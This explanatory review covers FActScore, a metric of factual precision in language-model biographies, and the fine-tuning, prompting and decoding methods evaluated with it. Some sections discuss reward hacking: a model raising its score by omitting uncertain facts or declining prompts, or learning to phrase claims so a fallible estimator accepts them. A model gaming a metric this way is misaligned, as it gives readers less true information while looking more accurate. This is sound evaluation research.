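# FActScore as an optimization target: fine-tuning, prompting and decoding for factual biographies

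## What does FActScore measure, and what does it leave out?

FActScore measures the factual accuracy of long texts written by language models. It splits a text into short statements, checks each against a reference source, usually Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with short biographies as the test case. Researchers at first used the score to compare models, but within months some were also using it to improve them. FactTune, a fine-tuning method, uses it to rank a model's own biographies for training. Chain-of-Verification, a prompting method in which a model checks its own draft, was tested with it. The details of the score matter more when it is used this way, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior nobody wanted.

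### From a biography to a number

The prompt is "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Biographies suit FActScore because they consist mostly of specific, checkable claims, their subjects range from the very famous to the nearly unknown, and Wikipedia covers people fairly well.

Sentences are too coarse a unit for scoring factual accuracy. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues collected, a sentence carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore score atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. For example, one generated sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances breaks into eight atomic facts. Wikipedia supports four of them: that she has appeared in various shows, that one of these was *ASAP*, what the letters stand for, and that it is a TV show. It does not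 support the two claims that she appeared in other programmes, and the remaining two facts, that those programmes are TV shows, are irrelevant if she was never in them.

Formally, let $y$ be a response, $A_y$ the list of atomic facts in it and $C$ the knowledge source. The factual precision of the response is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

and the FActScore of a model $M$ over a set of prompts $X$ is

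$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,].$$

FActScore is the average precision of a model's biographies across the prompts it answered. Prompts it declined don't affect the score. Each biography counts equally, so one with five facts has as much weight as one with sixty.

FActScore's definition rests on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. These assumptions hold tolerably well for biographies. Pairs of human raters agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the system that wrote the text. Most of their disagreements were over debatable facts, such as whether Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article describes him as one, but metal detectors, for which he is known, already existed when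 he patented his.

Min and colleagues paid freelance fact-checkers to label biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The fact-checkers could also mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt. The published percentages can be reproduced only if those facts stay in the denominator, so irrelevant facts lowered a system's score. The automatic version of the score has no label for irrelevant facts.

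Wikipedia is incomplete. When Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, they found support for three. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) therefore uses Google Search to recheck facts that Wikipedia doesn't support, and VeriScore, a later metric of the same family, uses web search from the start.

### Scoring without people

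Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography. That is affordable for a one-off comparison but too expensive for training, which needs scores for thousands of texts and new scores as the model changes. The estimator replaces the fact-checkers with an automatic pipeline. InstructGPT splits each sentence into atomic facts, a retrieval program finds relevant passages in Wikipedia, and a judge model receives the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". A stricter variant also hides the words of the fact one at a time and tests how well a separate model can fill them in from the source text. The fact passes only if both checks support it. In the notes to the released software, Min (2023) puts the price at about $1 per 100 sentences, or roughly eight cents for a biography of the length ChatGPT wrote.

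The best-known figure for the estimator's accuracy, the error of "less than 2%" that Min and colleagues report, depends on picking the right variant for each model. With an open 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as judge and both checks in place, the estimator gave ChatGPT's biographies 58.7%, against 58.3% from the human raters, but it gave PerplexityAI's 61.6%, almost ten points too low. With ChatGPT as the judge and retrieval alone, it gave ChatGPT's biographies 65.1%, nearly seven points too high, while PerplexityAI's score of 72.3% was nearly right.

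An average can also be accurate when verdicts on individual facts are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but its mistakes were more often facts wrongly marked "supported", so its totals were too high.

Later work shows that the score depends heavily on which model acts as judge. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the pipeline with open models and rescored the same ChatGPT biographies, getting 49.7% with a Qwen model as judge and 78.4% with Olmo. When they scored ten models with their preferred combination, the results still correlated with the original ones at above 0.99, so the ranking of models is much more stable than any individual score. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, tested the metric by scoring English Wikipedia summaries against English Wikipedia.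 The scores should have been 100% but typically fell between 90% and 100%.

A steady bias in the estimator does little harm when ranking models. Estimator error is a bigger problem in training, because the model's writing changes as it learns and may stop resembling the text on which that error was measured.

Models have improved a lot on these prompts since 2023. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its o3 model list the claims in each biography and check them by browsing the web. When the models writing the biographies could also browse, gpt-5-thinking got 1.0% of claims wrong and o3 got 5.7% wrong, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without browsing, the rates were 3.7% and 24.2%, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. VentureBeat reported an error rate of 2.97% for xAI's Grok 4.1 in November 2025, down from 9.89%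 for earlier versions. OpenAI's numbers can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 58.3%, because the judge and the source are both different, and its charts give error rates without the number of claims behind them.

### What the score omits

FActScore measures a biography's precision but not its recall, which is how much it covers of what a reader ought to learn. Min and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and warn that a model may score higher because it often declines to answer or writes fewer facts. Their example is a short, almost entirely correct biography of Mary I of England. It describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but omits how she regained it, which is central to her story. Equal weighting makes this worse, since a fact that explains a whole life counts no more than a minor date.

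In the 2023 results, some models with similar scores gave very different numbers of facts. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable precision, but GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. Vicuna and Alpaca, open models of the same size, scored almost alike but gave about 51 and 17 facts. Min and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the share of declined prompts and the average number of facts alongside the score. Some recent work does report the number of facts, including *Factuality on Demand* (2026), which uses it to measure informativeness. But that number includes false facts, so it is more useful to report the detail level, which is the number of supported facts in a response, with the score.

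### Why leaving things out pays

Two patterns in the human-rated data show how a system can raise its score by leaving things out. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure. For all three systems, facts late in a biography were wrong more often than facts near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggested that this happens because training texts repeat basics such as nationality and profession more often than other facts, and because early errors lead to later ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* found the same decline in longer biographies by GPT-4o and tested the explanations. The main cause was that the model runs out of things it reliably knows, rather than that early errors lead to later ones.

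A model can raise its FActScore by stopping early or by writing only about famous people. Suppose it scores 0.80 on a film star and 0.16 on an obscure botanist, for an average of 0.48. If it declines to write about the botanist, its average rises to 0.80, though its factual knowledge is unchanged.

The same thing happens within a single text. A hypothetical biography with 20 atomic facts, 12 of them supported by Wikipedia, scores 0.60. Cutting five doubtful facts, four of them false, leaves 11 supported facts out of 15 and raises the score to 0.73. Most readers would accept losing one true fact to remove four false ones. Cutting everything except three safe facts, such as the person's nationality, profession and year of birth, raises the score to 1.0, but the reader loses nine of the 12 true facts.

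There is a simple rule behind this. If a biography has $s$ supported facts out of $n$, and one removes $k$ facts of which $j$ are supported (leaving at least one fact), then

$$\frac{s-j}{n-k} > \frac{s}{n} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{j}{k} < \frac{s}{n}.$$

Deleting facts raises the score whenever they are less accurate than the current average, even if they are probably correct. At a score of 0.60, deleting a fact with a 55% chance of being right raises the score on average, and at 0.95, so does deleting one that is 90% certain. The accuracy a fact needs to be worth keeping therefore rises with the score, and the formula sets no limit on how much to cut.

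Shortening a response is not enough to make it more precise. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a training method that favours facts recurring across a model's several answers to the same question. In one of its experiments, a model was instead trained to prefer the shortest response over a randomly chosen one. The resulting model made very few factual claims, and its precision was poor. Precision improves when a model drops doubtful facts, and a short response can still contain them.

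### The length penalty

The released software contains a partial remedy that the definition above does not. In the code published by Min, a response with $n$ atomic facts has its precision multiplied by

$$p(n) = \begin{cases} \exp(1 - 10/n) & \text{if } n \le 10 \\ 1 & \text{if } n > 10. \end{cases}$$

The factor is 1 at ten facts, about 0.90 at nine, 0.37 at five and 0.10 at three, so the three-fact biography's score falls from 1.0 to about 0.10. Chataigner and colleagues explain that without such a factor, a response with one correct fact would score higher than a response with a hundred facts, 99 of them correct.

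But ten facts is a low threshold. Min equates it with about two sentences, and ChatGPT in 2023 averaged around 35 facts. In the invented example, a model that kept 11 of the 12 supported facts and dropped everything else would score 1.0 and receive no length penalty. So would a model that cut sixty facts to its ten safest. The penalty discourages very short answers, but models can still raise their scores by dropping less certain facts from longer ones.

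Not everyone applies the penalty for short answers. A user can switch it off by setting one parameter to zero, and the script that Min supplies for reproducing the published scores averages the proportions without it. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports FActScore without the penalty, on the assumption that its separate test of how well a model follows instructions will catch answers with too little detail. That choice is defensible, but it means that two papers can report different quantities as "FActScore" for the same short biographies.

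### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The machine learning counterpart is reward hacking, where a model raises its training score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. For example, OpenAI writes in the GPT-5 card that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

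A model can exploit FActScore wherever the estimator errs. Even a perfect estimator would reward a model for leaving out a fact that is probably true. People want some of this omission from a more careful writer. Whether it is caution or hacking depends on how much correct detail is lost along with the errors, and the score alone does not measure that loss.

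## How does training on FActScore work, and what did it gain?

FactTune, introduced in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), trains a language model to favour biographies with higher FActScores over those with lower ones. The FActScore estimator does all the ranking, which avoids the expense of human raters but makes the estimator's mistakes part of the training signal.

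### From scores to preference pairs

Tian and colleagues chose 355 well-known people with Wikipedia pages, 296 for training and 59 for testing. Llama-1 7B, an open model from Meta, wrote ten short biographies of each person, with sampling set to produce varied text. The FActScore estimator then scored each biography, using GPT-3.5 to extract its claims and a small Llama model to check them against Wikipedia.

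Each person's ten biographies form 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the higher-scoring biography becomes the preferred response and the other the rejected one; ties are excluded. The 296 people in the training set give at most 13,320 preference pairs from 2,960 scored biographies. At Min's price of about eight cents for a biography of ChatGPT's length, scoring them all would cost around $240, compared with nearly $12,000 for human fact-checkers.

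Only the order of the two scores matters, so a pair scoring 0.61 and 0.60 counts as much as one scoring 0.90 and 0.30. The number of facts has no effect.

### The DPO loss

Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate all the sampled biographies, good and bad, which teaches it the format. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses the pairs to make preferred biographies more likely relative to rejected ones. The loss compares how far training has shifted the two responses in a pair. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the shift is

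$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. A positive shift means that the response has become more likely since DPO began. With $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

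$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big),$$

and DPO minimizes its average over all the pairs.

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two shifts into a number between 0 and 1. At the start of training both shifts are zero, so $\sigma$ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response's shift increases relative to the rejected one's. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the reference, because with a larger $\beta$ a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss.

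DPO needs no separate reward model and no new text during training, so the estimator scores each biography only once. But the loss applies to the response as a whole, so if a preferred biography has 16 supported facts and 4 false ones, training makes all 20 more likely. The model can also pick up other differences between preferred and rejected texts, such as length. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), more factual responses tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so models trained with DPO learn to give much shorter answers.

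### Replacing Wikipedia with the model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues call the FActScore-trained version FactTune-FS. They also built FactTune-MC, for "model confidence", which needs no reference text. It builds pairs and applies the loss in the same way, but scores each biography by how consistently a model answers questions about its claims.

GPT-3.5 first turns each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question has to be precise, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also get the answer "basketball", and the mixed answers would wrongly suggest that the model is uncertain about the instrument. Llama-1 7B answers each question 20 times, and a program groups matching answers. The share of answers in the largest group is the claim's score, and the biography's score is the average over its claims.

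This procedure does not check whether the biography's claim matches the most common answer. If a biography gives Ma's birth year as 1953 and 14 of the 20 answers are 1955, the claim still scores 0.70. FactTune-MC therefore rewards a biography for covering topics on which the model is consistent. That works as long as consistent answers are usually right, but a wrong answer scores as highly as a right one if the model gives it just as consistently.

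### What the tuned models wrote

In the conference version of *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) reran the experiments with biographies of 463 people, using 125 of those people for testing. The table gives the average numbers of correct and incorrect facts per biography in both versions of the paper, with the percentage correct in brackets. All models have 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own assistant, trained on human preferences.

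| Model | 2023 preprint | 2024 conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 after SFT | 12.19 / 5.19 (70.1%) | 13.47 / 6.49 (68.7%) |
| Llama-2 with FactTune-FS | 17.06 / 2.00 (89.5%) | 19.32 / 2.76 (88.0%) |
| Llama-2 with FactTune-MC | 11.31 / 2.06 (84.6%) | 11.74 / 3.51 (78.3%) |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 / 6.41 (74.8%) | 21.41 / 6.30 (77.4%) |
| Llama-2-Chat with FactTune-FS | 19.94 / 4.06 (83.1%) | 20.02 / 4.38 (82.1%) |

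In the preprint, FactTune-FS removed three of SFT's roughly five errors per biography and added nearly five correct facts, so its higher score did not come from writing less. FactTune-MC removed almost as many errors but also lost about one correct fact per biography. Its biographies contained a third fewer correct facts than those of FactTune-FS, even though their scores were fairly close (84.6% against 89.5%).

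The best-known result, a 58% reduction in the error rate, comes from a different comparison, between Llama-2-Chat, which got 25.2% of its facts wrong, and a FactTune-FS model, which got 10.5% wrong. But the number of correct facts also fell, from 19.03 to 17.06, and the FactTune-FS model was trained specifically to write short biographies, while Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant. When Tian and colleagues applied FactTune-FS to Llama-2-Chat itself, only 83.1% of its facts were correct, which is a third fewer errors per fact than before. This result is more useful to anyone who wants to improve an existing assistant.

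The abstract of the conference version gives the reduction as 53%, but the error rates in its table, 22.6% and 12.0%, give a reduction of 47%. The 53% is the share of the error rate that remained. The gain for Llama-1 shrank between versions. FactTune-FS scored 81.2% in both, but the score of the SFT model it started from rose from 56.8% to 69.6%, which cut the gain from 24 percentage points to 12.

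### Did the model learn to please the estimator?

FactTune uses FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to measure the result, so a model that had learned to exploit the estimator would still score well. Tian and colleagues call this risk overoptimization and checked for it with human raters and GPT-4.

Human raters hired online received a response and the title of a Wikipedia article, and counted the facts and errors in the response. The table shows the share of correct facts for Llama-1 before and after tuning.

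| Task | Judge | After SFT | With FactTune-FS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Human raters | 0.582 | 0.846 | 0.264 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 0.669 | 0.921 | 0.252 |
| Medical questions | Human raters | 0.662 | 0.838 | 0.176 |
| Medical questions | FActScore | 0.534 | 0.806 | 0.272 |

On biographies, the human ratings showed as large a gain as FActScore did, though the raters scored both models lower. This is good evidence that the biographies became more accurate. On medical questions, the human ratings showed only about two-thirds of the gain in FActScore. The tuned model may have learned to phrase medical claims in ways that the estimator is more likely to accept. The difference could also be due to chance, since Tian and colleagues used only 25 responses per model.

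The GPT-4 check is weaker because it compares only six averages, for three models on two tasks. GPT-4 counted errors in each response, and its average counts correlated closely with FActScore's. This supports the claim that tuning reduced errors, but the comparison is too coarse to show whether FActScore exaggerated the reduction.

Tian and colleagues noticed that the tuned models wrote biographies in simpler, more direct sentences with less storytelling. GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 samples and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 samples. In the conference version of the paper, GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS more fluent than SFT in only 33% of samples, compared with 75% for FactTune-MC.

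Two biographies of the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani show the change. The SFT version follows his life from his birth and studies to his companies, but wrongly gives his birthplace as Mumbai. The FactTune-FS version correctly gives Aden, but it opens with his wealth and position, mentions his birth only near the end and omits his education. Its facts are more reliable, but it tells less of his life story, and FActScore measures only the first of these changes.

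### The same recipe with a smaller gain

Lin and colleagues tried this recipe on Llama-2 7B before they built FLAME, their method for training general assistants. The score rose from 37.9% after SFT to 41.6% after DPO. Supported facts per biography rose from 13.4 to 15.4, and errors fell from 21.8 to 20.7. DPO removed about 5% of the errors, compared with about 60% for FactTune-FS, also on Llama-2 7B.

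A shortage of data is not the reason, because Lin and colleagues had more: 4,950 biographies, or up to 22,275 pairs. Several other differences could matter:

- **People.** FactTune used well-known people. Lin and colleagues sampled evenly across nationalities, professions and degrees of fame, so the model had less knowledge to draw on.
- **Length.** After SFT, their biographies had about 35 facts, twice as many as FactTune's, and later facts are more often wrong.
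- **Sampling.** They used a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1.0, which makes the ten biographies of a person more alike and probably leaves less to learn from each pair.
- **Estimator.** They used the stricter variant of FActScore, in which a fact must pass two checks.

No experiment has separated these causes, but two later reruns narrow them down. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained on biographies of celebrities from a popularity ranking. Llama-2-Chat's score rose from 82.1% to 87.4% (29% fewer errors), and Llama-3 8B's rose from 86.4% to 91.9% (41% fewer). These biographies had 33 to 39 facts, so length alone doesn't prevent a large reduction in errors. However, the test covered only 44 people.

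The fame of the people tested doesn't fully explain the results either. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reran FactTune with Llama-3.1 8B and tested it on 183 people from the original FActScore data, as Lin and colleagues had. The score rose from 30.3% to 38.0% and errors fell by 24%. Both reruns began with newer or already aligned models, while Lin and colleagues began with a pre-trained one, so the starting model may matter as well.

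### Better texts can make a worse model

Lin and colleagues also tested whether more accurate training texts would help. They gave the pre-trained Llama-2 7B relevant Wikipedia passages while it wrote biographies, which raised its score from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model on these biographies without retrieval.

The model got worse when trained on the improved biographies. SFT on them gave 35.7%, against 37.9% for SFT on the model's own biographies. DPO with the improved biographies as preferred responses and the model's own as rejected ones gave 23.5%, with 34.9 errors per biography.

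Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the retrieved passages contain facts the model has not learned. Training on them encourages the model to write equally specific claims about other people, which it has to make up when it has no passages to draw on. Gu and colleagues found the same problem on their own test, where preferred answers written with a reference document lowered the score from 49.2% to 39.4%. FactTune avoids this because a model generates both texts in a pair without reference material. It trains a model to make better use of what it has already learned, so its gains depend on how much that is.

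### Keeping the assistant helpful

A biography writer can afford to specialize, but a general assistant also has to tell stories, give advice and follow instructions. FLAME tries to improve accuracy without weakening these abilities. It works as follows:

1. A model sorts instructions into those that need factual answers and those that don't. A brief history of coffee does, for example, but a story about a pig on the moon does not.
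2. In SFT, the model imitates human answers to the non-factual instructions and its own answers to the factual ones. This avoids teaching it facts it doesn't know.
3. In DPO, it trains on ordinary preference pairs, which reward following instructions well. For factual instructions it also trains on pairs ranked by factual precision. Lin and colleagues discard a factual pair if the two responses differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

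They measured helpfulness by win rate against a model trained with standard SFT and DPO, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the responses to 805 varied instructions. The comparison model's own win rate is 50% by definition. All the models below are versions of Llama-2 70B.

| Training | FActScore on biographies | Correct / incorrect facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, given five examples | 53.1 | 15.3 / 13.5 | not tested |
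| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Standard SFT and standard DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Standard SFT and factuality-only DPO | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 29.1% |
| FLAME (factuality-aware SFT and combined DPO) | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

Factuality-only DPO, which resembles FactTune, raised the score from 44.7 to 47.1 but won only 40.8% of comparisons with the standard model. SFT alone won 27.1%. Training for accuracy therefore made the assistant more helpful, but by less than ordinary preference training would have.

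FLAME's FActScore was 5.6 points higher than that of standard training, with slightly more correct facts and 19% fewer errors. The pre-trained model had scored 53.1, though with far fewer correct facts. Standard training lowered that score by almost 11 points, and FLAME recovered about half of the loss. FLAME's win rate was 51.2%. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, later reproduced its biography score but not its win rate.

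Lin and colleagues' examples suggest that FLAME learned to adjust its level of detail. Asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the standard model wrote a long biography with many errors, while FLAME wrote a shorter one, which most readers would prefer. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies.

The training signal was noisy. When Lin and colleagues ranked responses by the number of errors their automatic checker found, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.34 with a human ranking (1 would mean identical order). A better checker might have produced a larger gain.

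### Transfer to and from other topics

FactTune's gains carry over only partly to other subjects. When Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat on medical questions, its accuracy on biographies rose from 77.4% to 79.6%, compared with 82.1% after training on biographies. Training on biographies raised its accuracy on medical questions by less than two percentage points.

Mask-DPO transferred better but left biographies with fewer correct facts. It changes the DPO loss so that only the correct sentences of a preferred response and the incorrect sentences of a rejected one count. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B this way on about 8,000 questions covering 2,682 topics. Its FActScore on biographies rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, close to the 40.5% of the much larger 70B model. Errors fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The model lost one correct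 fact for every three or four errors it removed. Gu and colleagues' rerun of FactTune scored 1.4 points lower but kept 15.9 correct facts, and some readers would prefer it.

Gu and colleagues also found that variety in the training data matters. When they used a third of the data, training on one question for each of the 2,682 topics gave 69.0% on their own test, while three questions for each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. These percentages come from the same automatic annotator that chose the training pairs. The full method gained 28 points on the test by that annotator's scoring, but only six by FActScore. The annotator scores sentences and FActScore scores atomic facts, but the gap is still a reason to judge a tuned model with a metric not used in its training.

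Yuan and colleagues trained models only on biographies and tested them on three other tasks. Accuracy rose by two to three points on open-ended factual prompts and fell by three to four on short questions. On questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he received the 1921 prize), Llama-2-Chat improved from 23.0% to 36.2%, while Llama-3 dropped from 82.9% to 56.0%.

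Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to how little the training changes the model's output outside biographies. On open-ended prompts, tuning altered about a third as many of Llama-2-Chat's word choices as it did on biographies. That fits the small gains, but it doesn't explain why Llama-3 lost 27 points.

Their remedy, atomic preference tuning, adds preference pairs about single facts. The model judges repeatedly whether a fact is true, and when its answers conflict, a correct and an incorrect answer form a pair. Adding these pairs to DPO training raised Llama-3's average over all four tasks from 72.6% to 76.2%, still below the untuned model's 78.2%.

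## Can prompting or decoding raise the score without retraining?

Prompting and decoding methods leave a model's weights unchanged. Prompting methods add steps, such as having the model check its own draft, and work even on models available only through an API. Decoding methods change how the model chooses each word, which requires access to its internal calculations. In most of this work, FActScore is used only for evaluation, so the model can't learn the estimator's weaknesses. But a method can still score well by deleting doubtful facts, so fact counts matter as much here as in training.

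### How Chain-of-Verification works

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had one model carry out four steps:

1. It drafts a response.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test its claims. If the draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, the question might be when the war started and ended.
3. It answers the questions from its own knowledge, without a search engine.
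4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, a draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The answer to "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is Chicago, so the final list leaves her out.

Prompting or decoding can raise the score without retraining because a model may get a fact wrong in a long text but right when asked about it separately. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were correct, but when asked a separate question about each name, it answered about 70% correctly.

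The variants of Chain-of-Verification differ in what the model can see when it answers the questions:

- **Joint.** The model writes the questions and answers in one go, with the draft in view.
- **Factored.** Each question goes into a separate prompt, without the draft or the other answers.
- **Factor+revise.** The model answers as in the factored variant. A further prompt for each question then compares the answer with the draft, and the model uses any inconsistencies it finds when it rewrites.

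Hiding the draft helps because language models tend to repeat text already in their context. If the draft gives a wrong birthplace, a model that can see the draft is likely to repeat the error, and the check misses it.

The wording of a question can also reveal the draft's claim, as it does in yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared yes/no questions with open ones on lists drawn from Wikipedia categories. In the factored variant, 22% of the final list entries were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. In the joint variant, where the model could see the draft, 15% were correct with either kind.

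### Where the gain on biographies came from

For the biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues gave Llama 65B three examples to imitate and scored the results with the stricter variant of the estimator. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last two come from multiplying the score by the number of facts and are approximate because FActScore averages over biographies rather than over facts.

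| System | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported (approx.) | Unsupported (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| with joint verification | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| with factored verification | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| with factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 41.3 | 64.9 | 26.8 | 38.1 |
| PerplexityAI | 61.6 | 40.8 | 25.1 | 15.7 |

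Factor+revise raised the score by 15.5 points, mostly by deleting errors. Unsupported facts per biography fell by about half, from 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only from 9.3 to 8.8.

The explicit comparison with the draft raised the score more than hiding the draft did. Moving from joint to factored verification added 2.9 points but lost a few more supported facts. Adding the comparison raised the score another 7.7 points, with more supported facts and fewer errors. Without the comparison, the model seems to have dropped a good deal of correct material along with the mistakes.

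Llama 2 70B Chat has the lowest score in the table, but its biographies contained about three times as many supported facts as those of factor+revise. They also contained about 38 errors each, so few people would choose to use them without checking them. But a reader with time to check every claim could learn more from them.

Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that FActScore is comparable across models even when their biographies differ in length, because it divides by the number of facts. To test this, they cut Llama 2 70B Chat's biographies to ten sentences, and the score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7.

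That answers one version of the objection, that the chat model scores low simply because it writes too much. But cutting a text at the tenth sentence removes true and false facts alike, whereas Chain-of-Verification picks out the doubtful ones. The clipped texts were probably also still much longer than the factor+revise texts they were meant to match. At the 4.4 facts per sentence that Min and colleagues measured for ChatGPT, ten sentences hold about 44 facts, against 12.3 for factor+revise. A closer test would have the chat model keep only the dozen facts it is surest of, though no adjustment for length can measure how much a reader learns.

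### Did it beat a system with web search?

Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that Chain-of-Verification outperformed PerplexityAI, 71.4 to 61.6, and call this "particularly impressive" because PerplexityAI could search the web. But human raters had scored PerplexityAI at 71.5, so the estimator's score for it was almost ten points too low, an error about as large as Chain-of-Verification's lead.

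Dhuliawala and colleagues used only the estimator to score the biographies they generated, so its error on them is unknown. If the estimator was accurate on those biographies, the two systems would be tied.

The human labels also show that irrelevant facts lowered PerplexityAI's score. Min and colleagues found that it often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and the raters marked more of its facts as irrelevant than as unsupported. About 85% of its relevant facts were supported. Even by the estimator's low figure, PerplexityAI gave about 25 supported facts per biography, nearly three times as many as factor+revise. It also stayed ahead on the rarest facts, where a model without search has little information to draw on.

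### Later tests of Chain-of-Verification

Two later groups reran the method on biographies, and neither found a gain like the original. *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the 183 people from the FActScore data. With Llama 2 7B Chat, the score rose from 53.2 to 54.8 while the number of facts fell from 16.8 to 9.8. With the 70B version, the score rose from 63.1 to 64.0 and the number of facts fell from 20.0 to 16.5. Neither gain was statistically significant.

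Multiplied out, the figures imply that the smaller model lost about 3.6 supported facts to remove 3.4 unsupported ones, which is a bad trade. Wang and colleagues don't describe a separate comparison step, so their version is closer to the factored variant than to factor+revise, which may explain part of the disappointing result.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) used factor+revise in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*. They work at Meta, as did most of the method's inventors. They asked Llama 3.1 for biographies with as many specific details as possible and scored them with VeriScore's F1, which combines precision and recall. A biography needed 43 supported claims for full recall, so a short one could not score well however accurate it was.

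| Method | F1, 70B model | F1, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 37.1 | 28.9 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 37.7 | 25.1 |
| Chain-of-Verification with retrieved passages | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| Ten retrieved passages before writing | 43.8 | 41.4 |

Chen and colleagues explain that Chain-of-Verification often shortened responses, which lowered recall even though precision was high. Biographies that a 70B model wrote with this method won only 31.3% of comparisons with those it wrote unaided. Giving the model ten relevant passages before it wrote helped far more than having it check its own work.

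Self-checking can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) makes the same point outside biographies. It describes a test of Chain-of-Verification on four models, with questions about molecular formulas, crystal structures and formation energies. Once the scoring allowed for an unusual minus sign, the error rate on formation energies was 29.5% with Chain-of-Verification and 31.3% without it. The paper counts this as no improvement and attributes the result to the models not knowing the reference values.

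There appears to be no rerun on Llama 65B, the model used in the original experiment. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) lists the 71.4 in its results, but that figure is copied from the original paper. The 2026 reproduction by Amatya and colleagues covers only training methods. So the original result may well hold for Llama 65B, but there is little evidence that it extends to newer chat models.

### Checking facts against other drafts

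Wang and colleagues had more success with their own prompting method, self-endorsement. The model writes ten biographies of the same person and splits each into facts. It then checks every fact against the other nine biographies and writes a new one from the facts that most of them support. As with FactTune-MC, the reasoning is that a model is more likely to repeat something it knows than something it has made up.

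Llama 2 7B Chat's score rose from 53.2 to 67.7, and the 70B model's from 63.1 to 73.1. The number of facts per biography fell only slightly, from 16.8 to 14.9 for the 7B model and from 20.0 to 18.3 for the 70B model. Multiplying the score by the number of facts, as before, shows that both models gained about one supported fact per biography and lost roughly two to three unsupported ones. The final text can draw on all ten drafts, so it can include correct facts that any single draft missed.

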